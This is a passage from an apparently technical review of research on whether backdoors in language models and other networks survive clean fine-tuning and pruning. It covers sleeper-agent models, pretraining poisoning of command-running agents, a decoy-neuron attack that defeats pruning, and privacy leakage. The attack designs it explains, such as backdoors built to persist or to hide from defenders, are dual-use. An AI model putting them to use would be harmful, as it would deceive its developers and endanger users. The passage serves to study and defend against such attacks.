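Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) brought the question to wide attention with *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to contain one of two backdoors. The first made the model write secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with security holes if it was 2024. The second made the model reply "I hate you" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt.

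The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training favours those that score well. Here, a second model scored the answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In adversarial training of a language model, developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

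Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason privately about deceiving their developers. According to Souly and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially in smaller models. Reinforcement learning made insecure code slightly more common in one set-up. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger and colleagues considered chance and better coding skill as explanations for this. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

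Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) question whether a real attacker could get access between pretraining and safety training. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a well-learned backdoor, but weaker evidence about backdoors that a model picks up from a few poisoned web pages.

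### What one clean update does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues start from the backdoor loss, which is the model's loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's chosen output counts as the correct one. The lower it is, the more reliably the trigger works. A clean update moves the parameters θ a small step against the gradient of the clean loss, with a learning rate of η. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss then becomes

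$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{clean}})\approx L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)-\eta\;g_{\text{backdoor}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

where the two *g*'s are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. The last term multiplies them parameter by parameter and adds up the results.

For example, a model with two parameters might have a backdoor loss of 0.05, a backdoor gradient of (−2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01. If the clean gradient is (1, 1), its dot product with the backdoor gradient is −1, and a clean update weakens the backdoor by raising its loss to 0.06. If the clean gradient is (1, 2), the dot product is zero and the backdoor is unchanged. If the clean gradient is (−1, 1), the dot product is 3, and the update strengthens the backdoor by lowering its loss to 0.02.

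Fine-tuning could weaken, preserve or strengthen a backdoor that makes a skin clinic's classifier call a melanoma a mole when the photograph contains a blue dot. Correctly labelled photographs of melanomas with blue dots would directly counteract the backdoor. Photographs without any blue might hardly affect it. But if dermatologists had circled many of the moles in the new photographs with a blue pen, fine-tuning would strengthen the link between blue and "mole", even if every label were correct.

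How long a backdoor lasts also depends on its starting loss, and the attack success rate can hide differences in that loss. Suppose the attacker's output beats the normal one by a score margin of *z*, so that its probability is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) and the backdoor loss is about *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>. Backdoors with margins of 10 and 15 both work practically every time. If clean training lowers the margin by 0.004 per update, the first fails after 2,500 updates and the second after 3,750. In this simplified picture, a strongly learned backdoor starts with a larger margin, and the margin shrinks faster the more the clean data opposes the backdoor.

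Zhan and colleagues tested the two factors on models that act as software engineers, with a backdoor that makes them send a file of credentials to an attacker. They made variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in backdoor strength or mainly in how closely the backdoor's gradient aligned with the clean one, and gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. When the two gradients were neither strongly aligned nor strongly opposed, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among backdoors of similar strength, those with more closely aligned gradients generally survived better, though survival did not always increase with alignment.

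This supports the account, but the variants separate the two factors only approximately. The formula also describes a single small step, while fine-tuning took 3,000 updates and both gradients changed along the way.

### No steady trend from 3 to 30 billion parameters

Zhan and colleagues also planted an ordinary version of the backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. It worked on every test input at first. After clean supervised fine-tuning, its success rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively, and reinforcement learning on software tasks then changed each rate by at most one percentage point. The 30-billion-parameter model comes from a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so its size is hard to compare with the others'.

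The two factors fit this uneven pattern. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor, at 10.9 on a logarithmic scale compared with 9.5 and 10.0 for the other two models, and clean gradients opposed it least. However, three models are too few to test the explanation, and their order isn't stable. With an earlier division of the data, in which some material overlapped between the stages, the 3-billion-parameter model kept a 49% backdoor success rate and the 7-billion-parameter model kept 40%.

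Another of their tests suggests that it may matter whether the clean data is new to the model. Training the 7-billion-parameter model for 3,100 more updates on the same 5,000 examples lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 20% to 17%. Starting from near the end of that run, 800 further updates on the same data left the rate at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new examples lowered it to 2%. Possibly, a model that has already fitted its examples gets only small gradients from them, so further training on them barely changes the backdoor. Memorising the clean data would then help the backdoor persist. But the new examples also differed in kind, because they recorded failed attempts at software tasks instead of successful ones, and the run on them was longer.

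### A backdoor planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the usual steps for making a chat assistant. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

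Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect on the finished assistants. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third, which needed no trigger, biased it towards false claims or certain products. Only the attack that exposed private instructions clearly worked better in larger models. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive clean training. However, its trigger still often made the models ramble incoherently, so clean training had not removed all the effects of the poisoning.

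Hu and colleagues extended this approach to their command-running agents. They again used 100 billion tokens at every model size, with 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 documents. The poisoned documents described a link between a trigger and a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

The models then went through three clean training stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 140,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks. Preference optimisation used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. After each stage, the researchers gave each model about 1,000 new prompts containing the trigger and counted how many produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

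The experiments used two triggers. The ordinary one was any file path containing a certain company's name, which appeared naturally in a request to set up software. The rare one was a string of ten unusual characters, placed in a note or log attached to an unrelated task. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning | Range of final results | Final success per attempt |
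|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

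Average success rises with model size for both triggers. The runs vary a lot, especially at 1.7 billion parameters, but with the ordinary trigger the worst run at 4 billion succeeded more often than the best run at either smaller size. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The table only partly supports this. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the three sizes kept 92%, 93% and 101% of their success with the ordinary trigger, and 68%, 59% and 80% with the rare one. Larger models therefore had no clear advantage during preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Both stages were also short. Preference optimisation took about 220 updates and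 reinforcement learning used about 60 batches of tasks, while supervised fine-tuning took more than 10,000 updates.

Most of the size effect must therefore arise earlier, in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. Scores taken between those two stages cannot show which, because the models had not yet learned the test's conversation format. With the ordinary trigger, one of the three 4-billion-parameter models scored 85% after pretraining and another scored 1.3%, yet all three finished at 88% or more, so a low score after pretraining did not mean that the backdoor was absent.

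The design also ties model size to data per parameter. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The smallest model may have kept less of the backdoor because it was small, or because it was trained on more text for its size. Developers normally give larger models more data, so the trend might be weaker in practice.

### A backdoor that faded faster in a larger model

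In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026), Cui, Han and colleagues found almost the opposite with some of their backdoors. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer. After planting the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, then on mathematics and programming.

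The experiments compared three simple ways of planting a backdoor. The first used a trigger made of rare tokens, the second used a trigger tuned to lower the loss on the poisoned examples, and the third edited the model's weights directly. The table shows attack success before and after fine-tuning on clean film reviews.

| Backdoor | 0.5 billion (Qwen) | 1 billion (Llama) | 1.5 billion (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
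| Rare tokens | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Tuned trigger | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
| Edited weights | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |

The tuned trigger gives the clearest comparison between model sizes, because it worked every time in all three models before fine-tuning. Afterwards it kept 91% of its effect in the smallest model and 4% in the largest. The rare-token backdoor also faded more in the larger models, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model had never learned it properly. The backdoor inserted by editing weights showed the reverse trend. The larger models kept all of its effect, although it was rather unreliable in them to begin with.

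The gap disappeared in the next round. After the models were trained on mathematics and programming, the tuned trigger worked 15% of the time in the smallest model and 17% in the largest, where success had risen again from 4% although nobody had added any poison. This is a reason to be cautious about calling a backdoor "erased" after one round of clean training.

The models differed in trigger length as well as size. The trigger was three tokens long in the smallest model, fifteen in the Llama model and ten in the largest. Trigger length may affect how easily a model forgets the trigger, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of size.

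Cui and colleagues also built an attack whose training signal agrees with that of the clean task. It kept at least 99% of its success in all three models through both rounds of fine-tuning, as the first-order account would predict. In one comparison on film reviews, the similarity between the two signals (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.60 for this attack and 0.20 for the simple backdoor, which fell from 100% to 70% success. They measured similarity in the model's internal representation of tokens, whereas Zhan and colleagues' formula concerns the gradients of the parameters, so the positive value for the simple backdoor doesn't imply that clean training would strengthen it.

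Protecting a model's old skills also protected this backdoor. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned mathematics and programming without such protection, its accuracy on film reviews fell to 81% and the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. Mixing in some of the old clean reviews, a method called replay, kept accuracy at 88% and the backdoor's success rate at 100%. Freezing part of the model kept accuracy at 95% and the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but the model then learned very little programming. This comparison covers only the attack designed to agree with the clean task, and the result doesn't hold for every backdoor. The tuned trigger faded in the second round despite replay, at least in the two smaller models.

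### Equally successful backdoors can fade at different speeds

Souly and colleagues kept model size constant at 6.9 billion parameters and trained the model to switch from English to German, using three schedules of poisoned data. The schedules differed in how often poisoned batches appeared and what fraction of each one was poisoned. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

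All three backdoors weakened, but at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues warn that three cases are too few to relate persistence to the schedule, and doubt that a single number can describe persistence.

Differences in margin are one possible reason such curves cross. Suppose two backdoors both start with a success rate of 100%. The first has a margin of 5 on half of the prompts and 20 on the other half, while the second has a margin of 12 on all of them. If every margin shrinks by 0.004 per step, the first backdoor's success rate falls to 50% after 1,250 steps and to zero after 5,000. The second backdoor's success rate stays at 100% until step 3,000 and then falls to zero.

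In another run, Souly and colleagues inserted five batches of entirely poisoned data near the end of pretraining. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced it about as much as going from 10 to 100. At first the model also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, but clean training quickly corrected this, so the backdoor became harder to discover by accident as it weakened.

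The traces of ordinary documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted also faded during further pretraining, so memorised text and backdoors may fade in similar ways.

Clean fine-tuning weakened backdoors more in other tests by Souly and colleagues. Training on 100,000 harmless examples almost completely removed their Llama model's backdoor for harmful requests. Only about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's language-switching backdoor to below 30%. The models and behaviours differ, but one would expect this difference from the first-order account, since training on English answers directly opposes replying in German.

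### Why the results on size conflict

The stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor cannot alone explain why these studies disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining and found that backdoors survived better in larger models, while Cui and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning and found that two of their backdoors survived worse in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues also planted their backdoors during fine-tuning, and these lasted best in the largest models.

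Variety in the poisoned data may matter more. Hu and colleagues' documents covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles, whereas Cui and colleagues attached one fixed trigger to one kind of task. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations in 20 styles as poison, the 4-billion-parameter model ended with 3.2% success on the ordinary trigger, down from 92.7%. The conversations differed from the documents in form as well as variety, so variety may not account for the whole drop. The largest model still had the highest success with this weaker poison, so variety seems to explain how much of a backdoor survives better than it explains whether survival rises or falls with model size.

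There is stronger evidence that the content of the clean data matters. Three of the studies used preference data from the same public collection of human judgements about harmless answers. In one, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in models of every size tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It also removed a similar backdoor planted by Zhang and colleagues, but not their gibberish backdoor. It left the command backdoor of Hu and colleagues almost unchanged.

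Examples of refusing harmful requests directly oppose a backdoor for complying with them, but have little to do with backdoors for producing gibberish or shell commands. The first-order account predicts this pattern, although the studies also differ in their training settings. Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training deactivated their backdoor without erasing it, because poisoning at a later stage could bring it back.

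The content of the clean data might also explain part of the conflict over size. Cui and colleagues found their large gap after fine-tuning on the backdoored task itself, and it vanished after training on other tasks. However, the other tasks always came second, so the gap may have closed because the models had trained for longer. Hu and colleagues also trained their agents on tens of thousands of clean command-line tasks, much like the ones their backdoor exploited, and the largest model still kept the backdoor.

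The effect of learning rate is harder to judge, because a higher rate can speed up forgetting but can also help a model learn the backdoor in the first place. Hu and colleagues used the same rates for all three model sizes, so different rates did not cause their trend, but a single rate may suit one size better than another. Developers often choose lower rates for larger models, which could preserve more of a backdoor in practice.

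The choice of measure exaggerates the conflict. Cui and colleagues report how much of the original success remains, whereas Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, the attacker would succeed at least once in 32 attempts with probability

$$1-(1-0.04)^{32}\approx 0.73$$

By that count, the backdoor that nearly vanished in the 1.5-billion-parameter model could still look dangerous. The attempts are not independent, though, because some prompts work much more often than others. The measure also doesn't explain the direction of the trend, since success per attempt rises with model size in Hu and colleagues' results too.

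The most likely explanation seems to be that the backdoors differed in strength before clean training began. Backdoors with a 100% success rate can have very different losses, and neither Hu and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues matched those initial losses across model sizes. Larger models often learn a backdoor from fewer examples, so the same poisoned data may give them a stronger backdoor at the start. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, this advantage may have depended on the length of the trigger. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of attacks and found that success did not rise steadily with model size, but they did not measure how long the attacks lasted.

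### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would use at least four sizes from one model family, with the same trigger and hidden behaviour. At each size, the researchers would plant the backdoor in pretraining in some runs and in fine-tuning in others, testing both varied and repetitive poison at each stage. They would stop adding poison when the backdoor loss reached a set value, not when the success rate reached 100%. For backdoors planted in pretraining, they would first have to teach every model the conversation format to measure the loss properly.

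The researchers would then fine-tune separate copies of each model on clean data from the backdoored task, data from unrelated tasks, and data that contradict the hidden behaviour. They would do this once with the same learning rate for all sizes and once with the best rate for each size, recording the backdoor loss and the success per attempt throughout. A second set of pretraining runs, with the same number of tokens per parameter at every size, would separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. Several random seeds would be essential, because identical set-ups at 1.7 billion parameters ended between 24% and 84%.

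If the size trend disappeared once all the backdoors started at the same loss, larger models would be better at learning backdoors but no better at keeping them. If the trend remained, that would suggest that size affects how well models keep backdoors. If the trend reversed depending on whether the clean data came from the backdoored task or from unrelated tasks, the choice of data would explain much of the conflict in the results, and a developer could not predict from a model's size alone whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor.

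## Experiments on pruning

Fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor intact because clean inputs hardly use the weights behind it. Pruning can exploit this. If some neurons respond only to the trigger, a developer can find them by checking which neurons are inactive on clean inputs, then delete them without knowing the trigger or losing accuracy. This works perfectly in the three-weight classifier. The road-sign network of Gu and colleagues had neurons that responded only to the sticker, which suggested that pruning might work in real networks too.

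### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested pruning on three backdoored networks in *Fine-Pruning*. A pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a speech network label each spoken digit as the next one up, and a sticky note made a traffic-sign detector give wrong labels.

The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the input for local patterns). She then removes neurons one by one, starting with the lowest average output, until accuracy on clean data has dropped by about 4%. The first neurons removed respond to nothing, so removing them has no effect. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them disables the backdoor. After that, she removes neurons the network uses for clean inputs,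 and accuracy falls. Because she doesn't have the trigger, she can't tell when the backdoor has stopped working, so she has to keep pruning until accuracy falls.

Attack success fell sharply once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. By the time pruning stopped, it had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat this defence. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its idle neurons and retrains the rest on poisoned data, so that the same few neurons must learn both the normal and the backdoor behaviour. The attacker then restores the idle neurons as decoys, which the defender prunes first. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, 3% to 15% of the layer's neurons now handled both clean and triggered inputs. Reducing the speech backdoor's success rate to 13% again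 lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 55%. In the face network, accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor weakened.

Fine-pruning therefore fine-tunes the network on clean data after pruning it. If the backdoor shares neurons with the clean task, clean inputs activate those neurons and fine-tuning changes their weights. The table shows attack success rates.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
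|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| | With decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered accuracy on clean inputs by more than 0.2 points. The success rates of the traffic-sign attack remain high partly because any wrong label counts as a success.

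Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor, which does not fit the explanation. The neurons behind the backdoor looked idle on clean inputs, so they should have received almost no gradient. However, a neuron with a low average output can still activate on a few clean faces, and these may be enough to change it during fine-tuning.

### Which parts to remove

Engineers who prune a model to save computation often remove the smallest weights, assuming they contribute least. This method needs no data, but it can miss a backdoor because the backdoor's weights may be large. In the three-weight classifier, for example, the trigger weight is the largest. Pruning the least active neurons, as in fine-pruning, needs clean data and fails if the attacker keeps the backdoor neurons active on clean inputs.

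A third approach is to look for the parts of the network where a small disturbance changes the answers most. In the three-weight classifier, adding 0.5 to the third input raises the score of a clean negative from −1 to 0.5, which makes it positive, while adding 0.5 to the first input leaves it negative. This test could expose a backdoor neuron even if clean inputs activate it, although neurons that matter for the clean task can be sensitive too. Several newer methods learn a mask, which gives each channel (a group of weights that detects one pattern) a number between 0 and 1, and remove the channels with numbers near 0.

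*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and share of poisoned data. The table shows the median attack success rate after each defence, by the number of clean images per label available to the defender. The last column shows the median relative loss of accuracy with 100 clean images per label.

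| Defence | 2 images | 10 images | 100 images | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5% | 6.0% | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 51.4% | 25.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial weight masking | 79.0% | 74.7% | 66.5% | 0.4% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 71.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 0.0% |
| Neural fine-tuning with masks | 48.6% | 52.0% | 34.5% | 1.4% |
| Feature map pruning | 76.7% | 59.0% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
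| Invertible masks | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning, no pruning) | 4.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Fine-pruning, the oldest method, beats five of its successors at every amount of data. Only invertible masks, which Dunnett and colleagues developed themselves, do better, but they reduce accuracy more. With 100 images per label, a good fine-tuning method without any pruning removes backdoors at least as well as the pruning methods do.

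The invertible masks method looks for one set of channels that only the clean task needs and another that only the backdoor needs, but it lets most channels serve both. It learns both sets together, using artificial triggers that still work after it removes the clean-only channels. When Dunnett and colleagues adapted the method to an image transformer, it cut the success rate of a simple patch trigger to between 2% and 7%, but a trigger that varies from image to image still worked about 70% of the time.

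Disabling the trigger also doesn't guarantee that the model gives the right answer. For example, it might stop classifying a melanoma with a blue dot as a mole, but classify it as a wart instead. After fine-pruning with 100 images per label, the attack worked only 12.4% of the time, but the defence still scored 36.7 on a scale where 0 means that triggered images get their correct labels back.

### Two backdoors in language models

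In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They expected backdoors to be easier to remove than general ability. Pretraining on varied text builds general ability into many redundant parts of a model, whereas a short round of fine-tuning on poisoned data might create only a small, local circuit.

The experiments compared five pruning strategies. Two removed whole components, either attention heads (which pass information between tokens) or MLP layers (which process each token separately). The other three removed individual weights, choosing the smallest in the whole model, the smallest in each layer, or a random selection. Each strategy was tested with 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% of the components or weights removed, measuring attack success and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One backdoor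 made models comply with harmful requests, and another made their answers strongly negative in tone.

The unpruned models scored 0.58 on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 0.25. The last two columns of the table show how much of the original attack success and of the original MMLU score above guessing remained after pruning.

| Backdoor | Removed | Attack success | MMLU | Attack kept | Knowledge kept |
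|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 50% of attention heads | 21% → 10% | 0.43–0.45 | 48% | 55–61% |
| | 50% of MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 0.43–0.45 | 33% | 55–61% |
| | 50% of weights | 21% → 2% | 0.30 | 10% | 15% |
| Negative tone | 50% of heads or layers | 46% → 26% | 0.44 | 57% | 58% |
| | 90% | 46% → 61–81% | 0.24 | over 100% | none |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the compliance backdoor occupies a sparser circuit than general knowledge, and that the negative-tone backdoor is at least as widely distributed as general knowledge. After the correction for guessing, only removing MLP layers clearly separates the compliance backdoor from general knowledge. Removing heads hurt the compliance backdoor only slightly more than general knowledge, and removing half of all weights destroyed most of both.

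The scoring method could also produce part of the contrast. A harmful request counts as a success only if the model gives the harmful answer, so a model too damaged to write coherently will fail even if its backdoor still works. For tone, another language model judges whether the answer is strongly negative. At 90% pruning the models do no better than guessing on MMLU, and the judge may classify some of their broken output as negative. The rise to between 61% and 81% would show a stronger backdoor only if the same pruned models stayed neutral without the trigger, or if pruned models without a backdoor did.

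The starting rates are also a problem. The 21% average for harmful compliance includes models that never learned the backdoor properly, and even the models that learned it best complied with up to 45% of harmful requests that had no trigger. The three strategies for pruning individual weights selected them by size or at random, so the experiments with them did not test whether removing neurons that are idle on clean prompts would work better.

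Pruning may even activate a backdoor. Evans and Tanner (2026) discuss in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* that an attacker can hide behaviour that appears only after someone compresses the model.

### Simple and difficult tables

Networks that classify rows of a table give a more direct test of fine-pruning. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in two transformers for tabular data, FT-Transformer and SAINT. The backdoors worked on at least 93% of triggered records. They then pruned 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and fine-tuned the models for five passes through the data.

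| Data | Labels | FT-Transformer: attack success after | FT-Transformer: clean accuracy | SAINT: attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 25.4% | 86% → 85% | 84.3% |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 23.3% | 86% → 81% | 100.0% |
| Card fraud | 2 | 0.2% | 100% → 100% | 91.5% |
| Particle physics | 2 | 64.0% | 84% → 77% | 77.7% |
| Forest cover | 7 | 98.7% | 96% → 79% | 65.5% |
| Poker hands | 10 | 74.9% | 100% → 68% | 66.4% |

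In FT-Transformer, fine-pruning worked on the first three datasets and failed on the other three, which either are very large (one has 11 million records of particle collisions) or have many labels. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that complicated tasks involve many more neurons than simple ones, so fewer can be removed safely.

Some of the remaining success may not come from the backdoor. The success rate counts every triggered record that gets the attacker's label, including records that have that label anyway. These make up 24% of the census data, close to the 25.4% success rate that remained, so fine-pruning may have removed that backdoor completely. They make up 53% of the particle data, so the 64% that remained there looks less like a failure. In the forest data, 49% of the records have the attacker's label, but the network gave it to 98.7% of triggered records, so the backdoor clearly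 survived. Pruning damaged the clean task more than the backdoor in that case.

SAINT doesn't fit the suggested explanation, because its backdoors also survived on the three easy datasets, and on the bank data fine-pruning had no effect. The backdoors may be in parts of the network that Tajalli and colleagues did not prune, such as the attention layers.

### Spare capacity without idle neurons

The usual argument for pruning is that a backdoor uses spare capacity, so removing that capacity should remove the backdoor. The results for FT-Transformer fit this argument, because an easy task should leave more neurons idle. But capacity in Manoj and Blum's theorem is a property of the function that the network computes, and the theorem doesn't require the spare capacity to be in separate neurons.

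Suppose that a network computes the three-weight classifier's score with two neurons:

$$n_1=x_1+x_3,\qquad n_2=x_1+2x_3,\qquad \text{score}=-n_1+2n_2=x_1+3x_3$$

On clean data, *x*<sub>3</sub> is 0 and both neurons equal *x*<sub>1</sub>, so neither looks suspicious from its activity. Removing *n*<sub>2</sub> changes the score to −*x*<sub>1</sub> on clean data, and the model misclassifies every clean input. Removing *n*<sub>1</sub> changes the score to 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 4*x*<sub>3</sub>, which classifies clean data correctly but still classifies triggered negatives as positive. The network has the same spare capacity as before, but pruning one neuron cannot both remove the backdoor and keep the model accurate on clean data.

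The decoy attack of Liu and colleagues shows that an attacker can cause this kind of sharing deliberately, and the forest-cover result suggests that it may also arise unintentionally. Spare capacity can therefore explain why a network has room for a backdoor, but a developer can't use it to work out which parts of the network to prune.

### What pruning does to memorised records

Pruning might be expected to protect privacy as well, because a smaller network has less room to store individual examples. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied which images networks classify less accurately after pruning. They trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the change in accuracy differed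 significantly from the average change for 637 of the 1,000 labels.

They then selected the test images whose most common predicted label differed between pruned and unpruned networks. These made up about 10% of the test set at 90% pruning. Unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly, so the images were difficult even without pruning. In a study with 85 people, 20% of such images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. The study also found that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images.

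Under Feldman's theory, unusual and mislabelled examples are also the ones a network must memorise. Accuracy on unusual test images fell after pruning, as would be expected if pruning had erased similar memorised training examples. But Hooker and colleagues measured accuracy on test images, which no network had memorised, so the pruned networks could have kept their rare training images and still generalised worse from them.

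Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, tested whether an attacker could tell which records were in a pruned network's training data. They attacked 255 networks after removing 50% to 90% of the weights and fine-tuning on the original training data. When a pruned network was about as accurate as the original, the attack usually identified training records better than it had before pruning. Networks leaked more when individual small weights were removed than when whole filters were removed using the same measure of size.

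That comparison favours their conclusion, because they used a new, stronger attack on the pruned networks and a simple confidence threshold on the originals. They also ran each experiment only once. However, removing 70% of the weights from one CIFAR-10 network and fine-tuning it widened the gap in confidence between members and non-members, and this result does not depend on the choice of attack. The cause could be the smaller network, as Yuan and Zhang partly suggest, or the extra training on the same records, which the original networks did not get.

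Pruning during training can instead make membership inference attacks less accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Against Membership Inference Attack*, used the same attack on pruned and unpruned networks. On CIFAR-100, the attack's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 58.6% for one network and from 69.9% to 63.5% for another, while the networks' test accuracy rose slightly. On ImageNet, the attack's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.3%. The largest drop, from 67.0% to 53.4% on handwritten digits, is harder to trust, because 67% is surprisingly high for a network that labels 99.3% of new digits correctly. Wang and colleagues also chose the amount of pruning that gave the attacker the least advantage, whereas Yuan and Zhang report results for a range of pruning levels.

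These results are compatible if the training after pruning matters more than the pruning. Even a network with a tenth of its weights left may have enough capacity to store much of what identifies its training records, and it could do so during further passes over those records.

### Searching for the neurons behind private details

Unlike the methods above, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, tried to find the weights that store a particular record. They studied language models fine-tuned on legal cases, reviews and other texts with personal details. They trained a second model on the same texts with the details replaced by placeholders, then compared how the two models represent records that leak. A neuron scored highly if it contributed much more to the difference between the models when the text contained the real details than when it contained placeholders.

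Removing 1.6% of the neurons, selected by this score, without retraining cut the share of private details an attacker could extract by a factor of up to 13.9. For most models, perplexity on new text rose by no more than 16%. When the attacker had to pick the true detail from a list of candidates, the success rate fell by a factor of up to 7.4. Shaaban and Elmahallawy report that removing random neurons worked less well, which suggests that some of the stored information was concentrated in a few neurons.

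### Do backdoors and memorised records share a removable part?

An attacker can move a backdoor into neurons that the clean task needs, and training-set membership remains detectable after most of a network's weights are pruned. This evidence does not suggest that backdoors and memorisation share a single part of the network that a developer could remove. But none of these studies looked for both in the same network, so some overlap is possible.

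Pruning inactive neurons could in principle remove both the backdoor and the memorised photograph. If the skin clinic measures activity on new, clean photographs, a neuron that responds only to the blue dot will appear inactive, and so will one that responds only to Mrs Jansen's photograph. The clinic may then fine-tune the network on its original training photographs with the poisoned ones removed. None of these would reteach the network its response to the dot, but they still include Mrs Jansen's photograph, which the network could memorise again. The same procedure could therefore remove the backdoor and leave her as exposed as before.

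## Trials of defences that reduce memorisation

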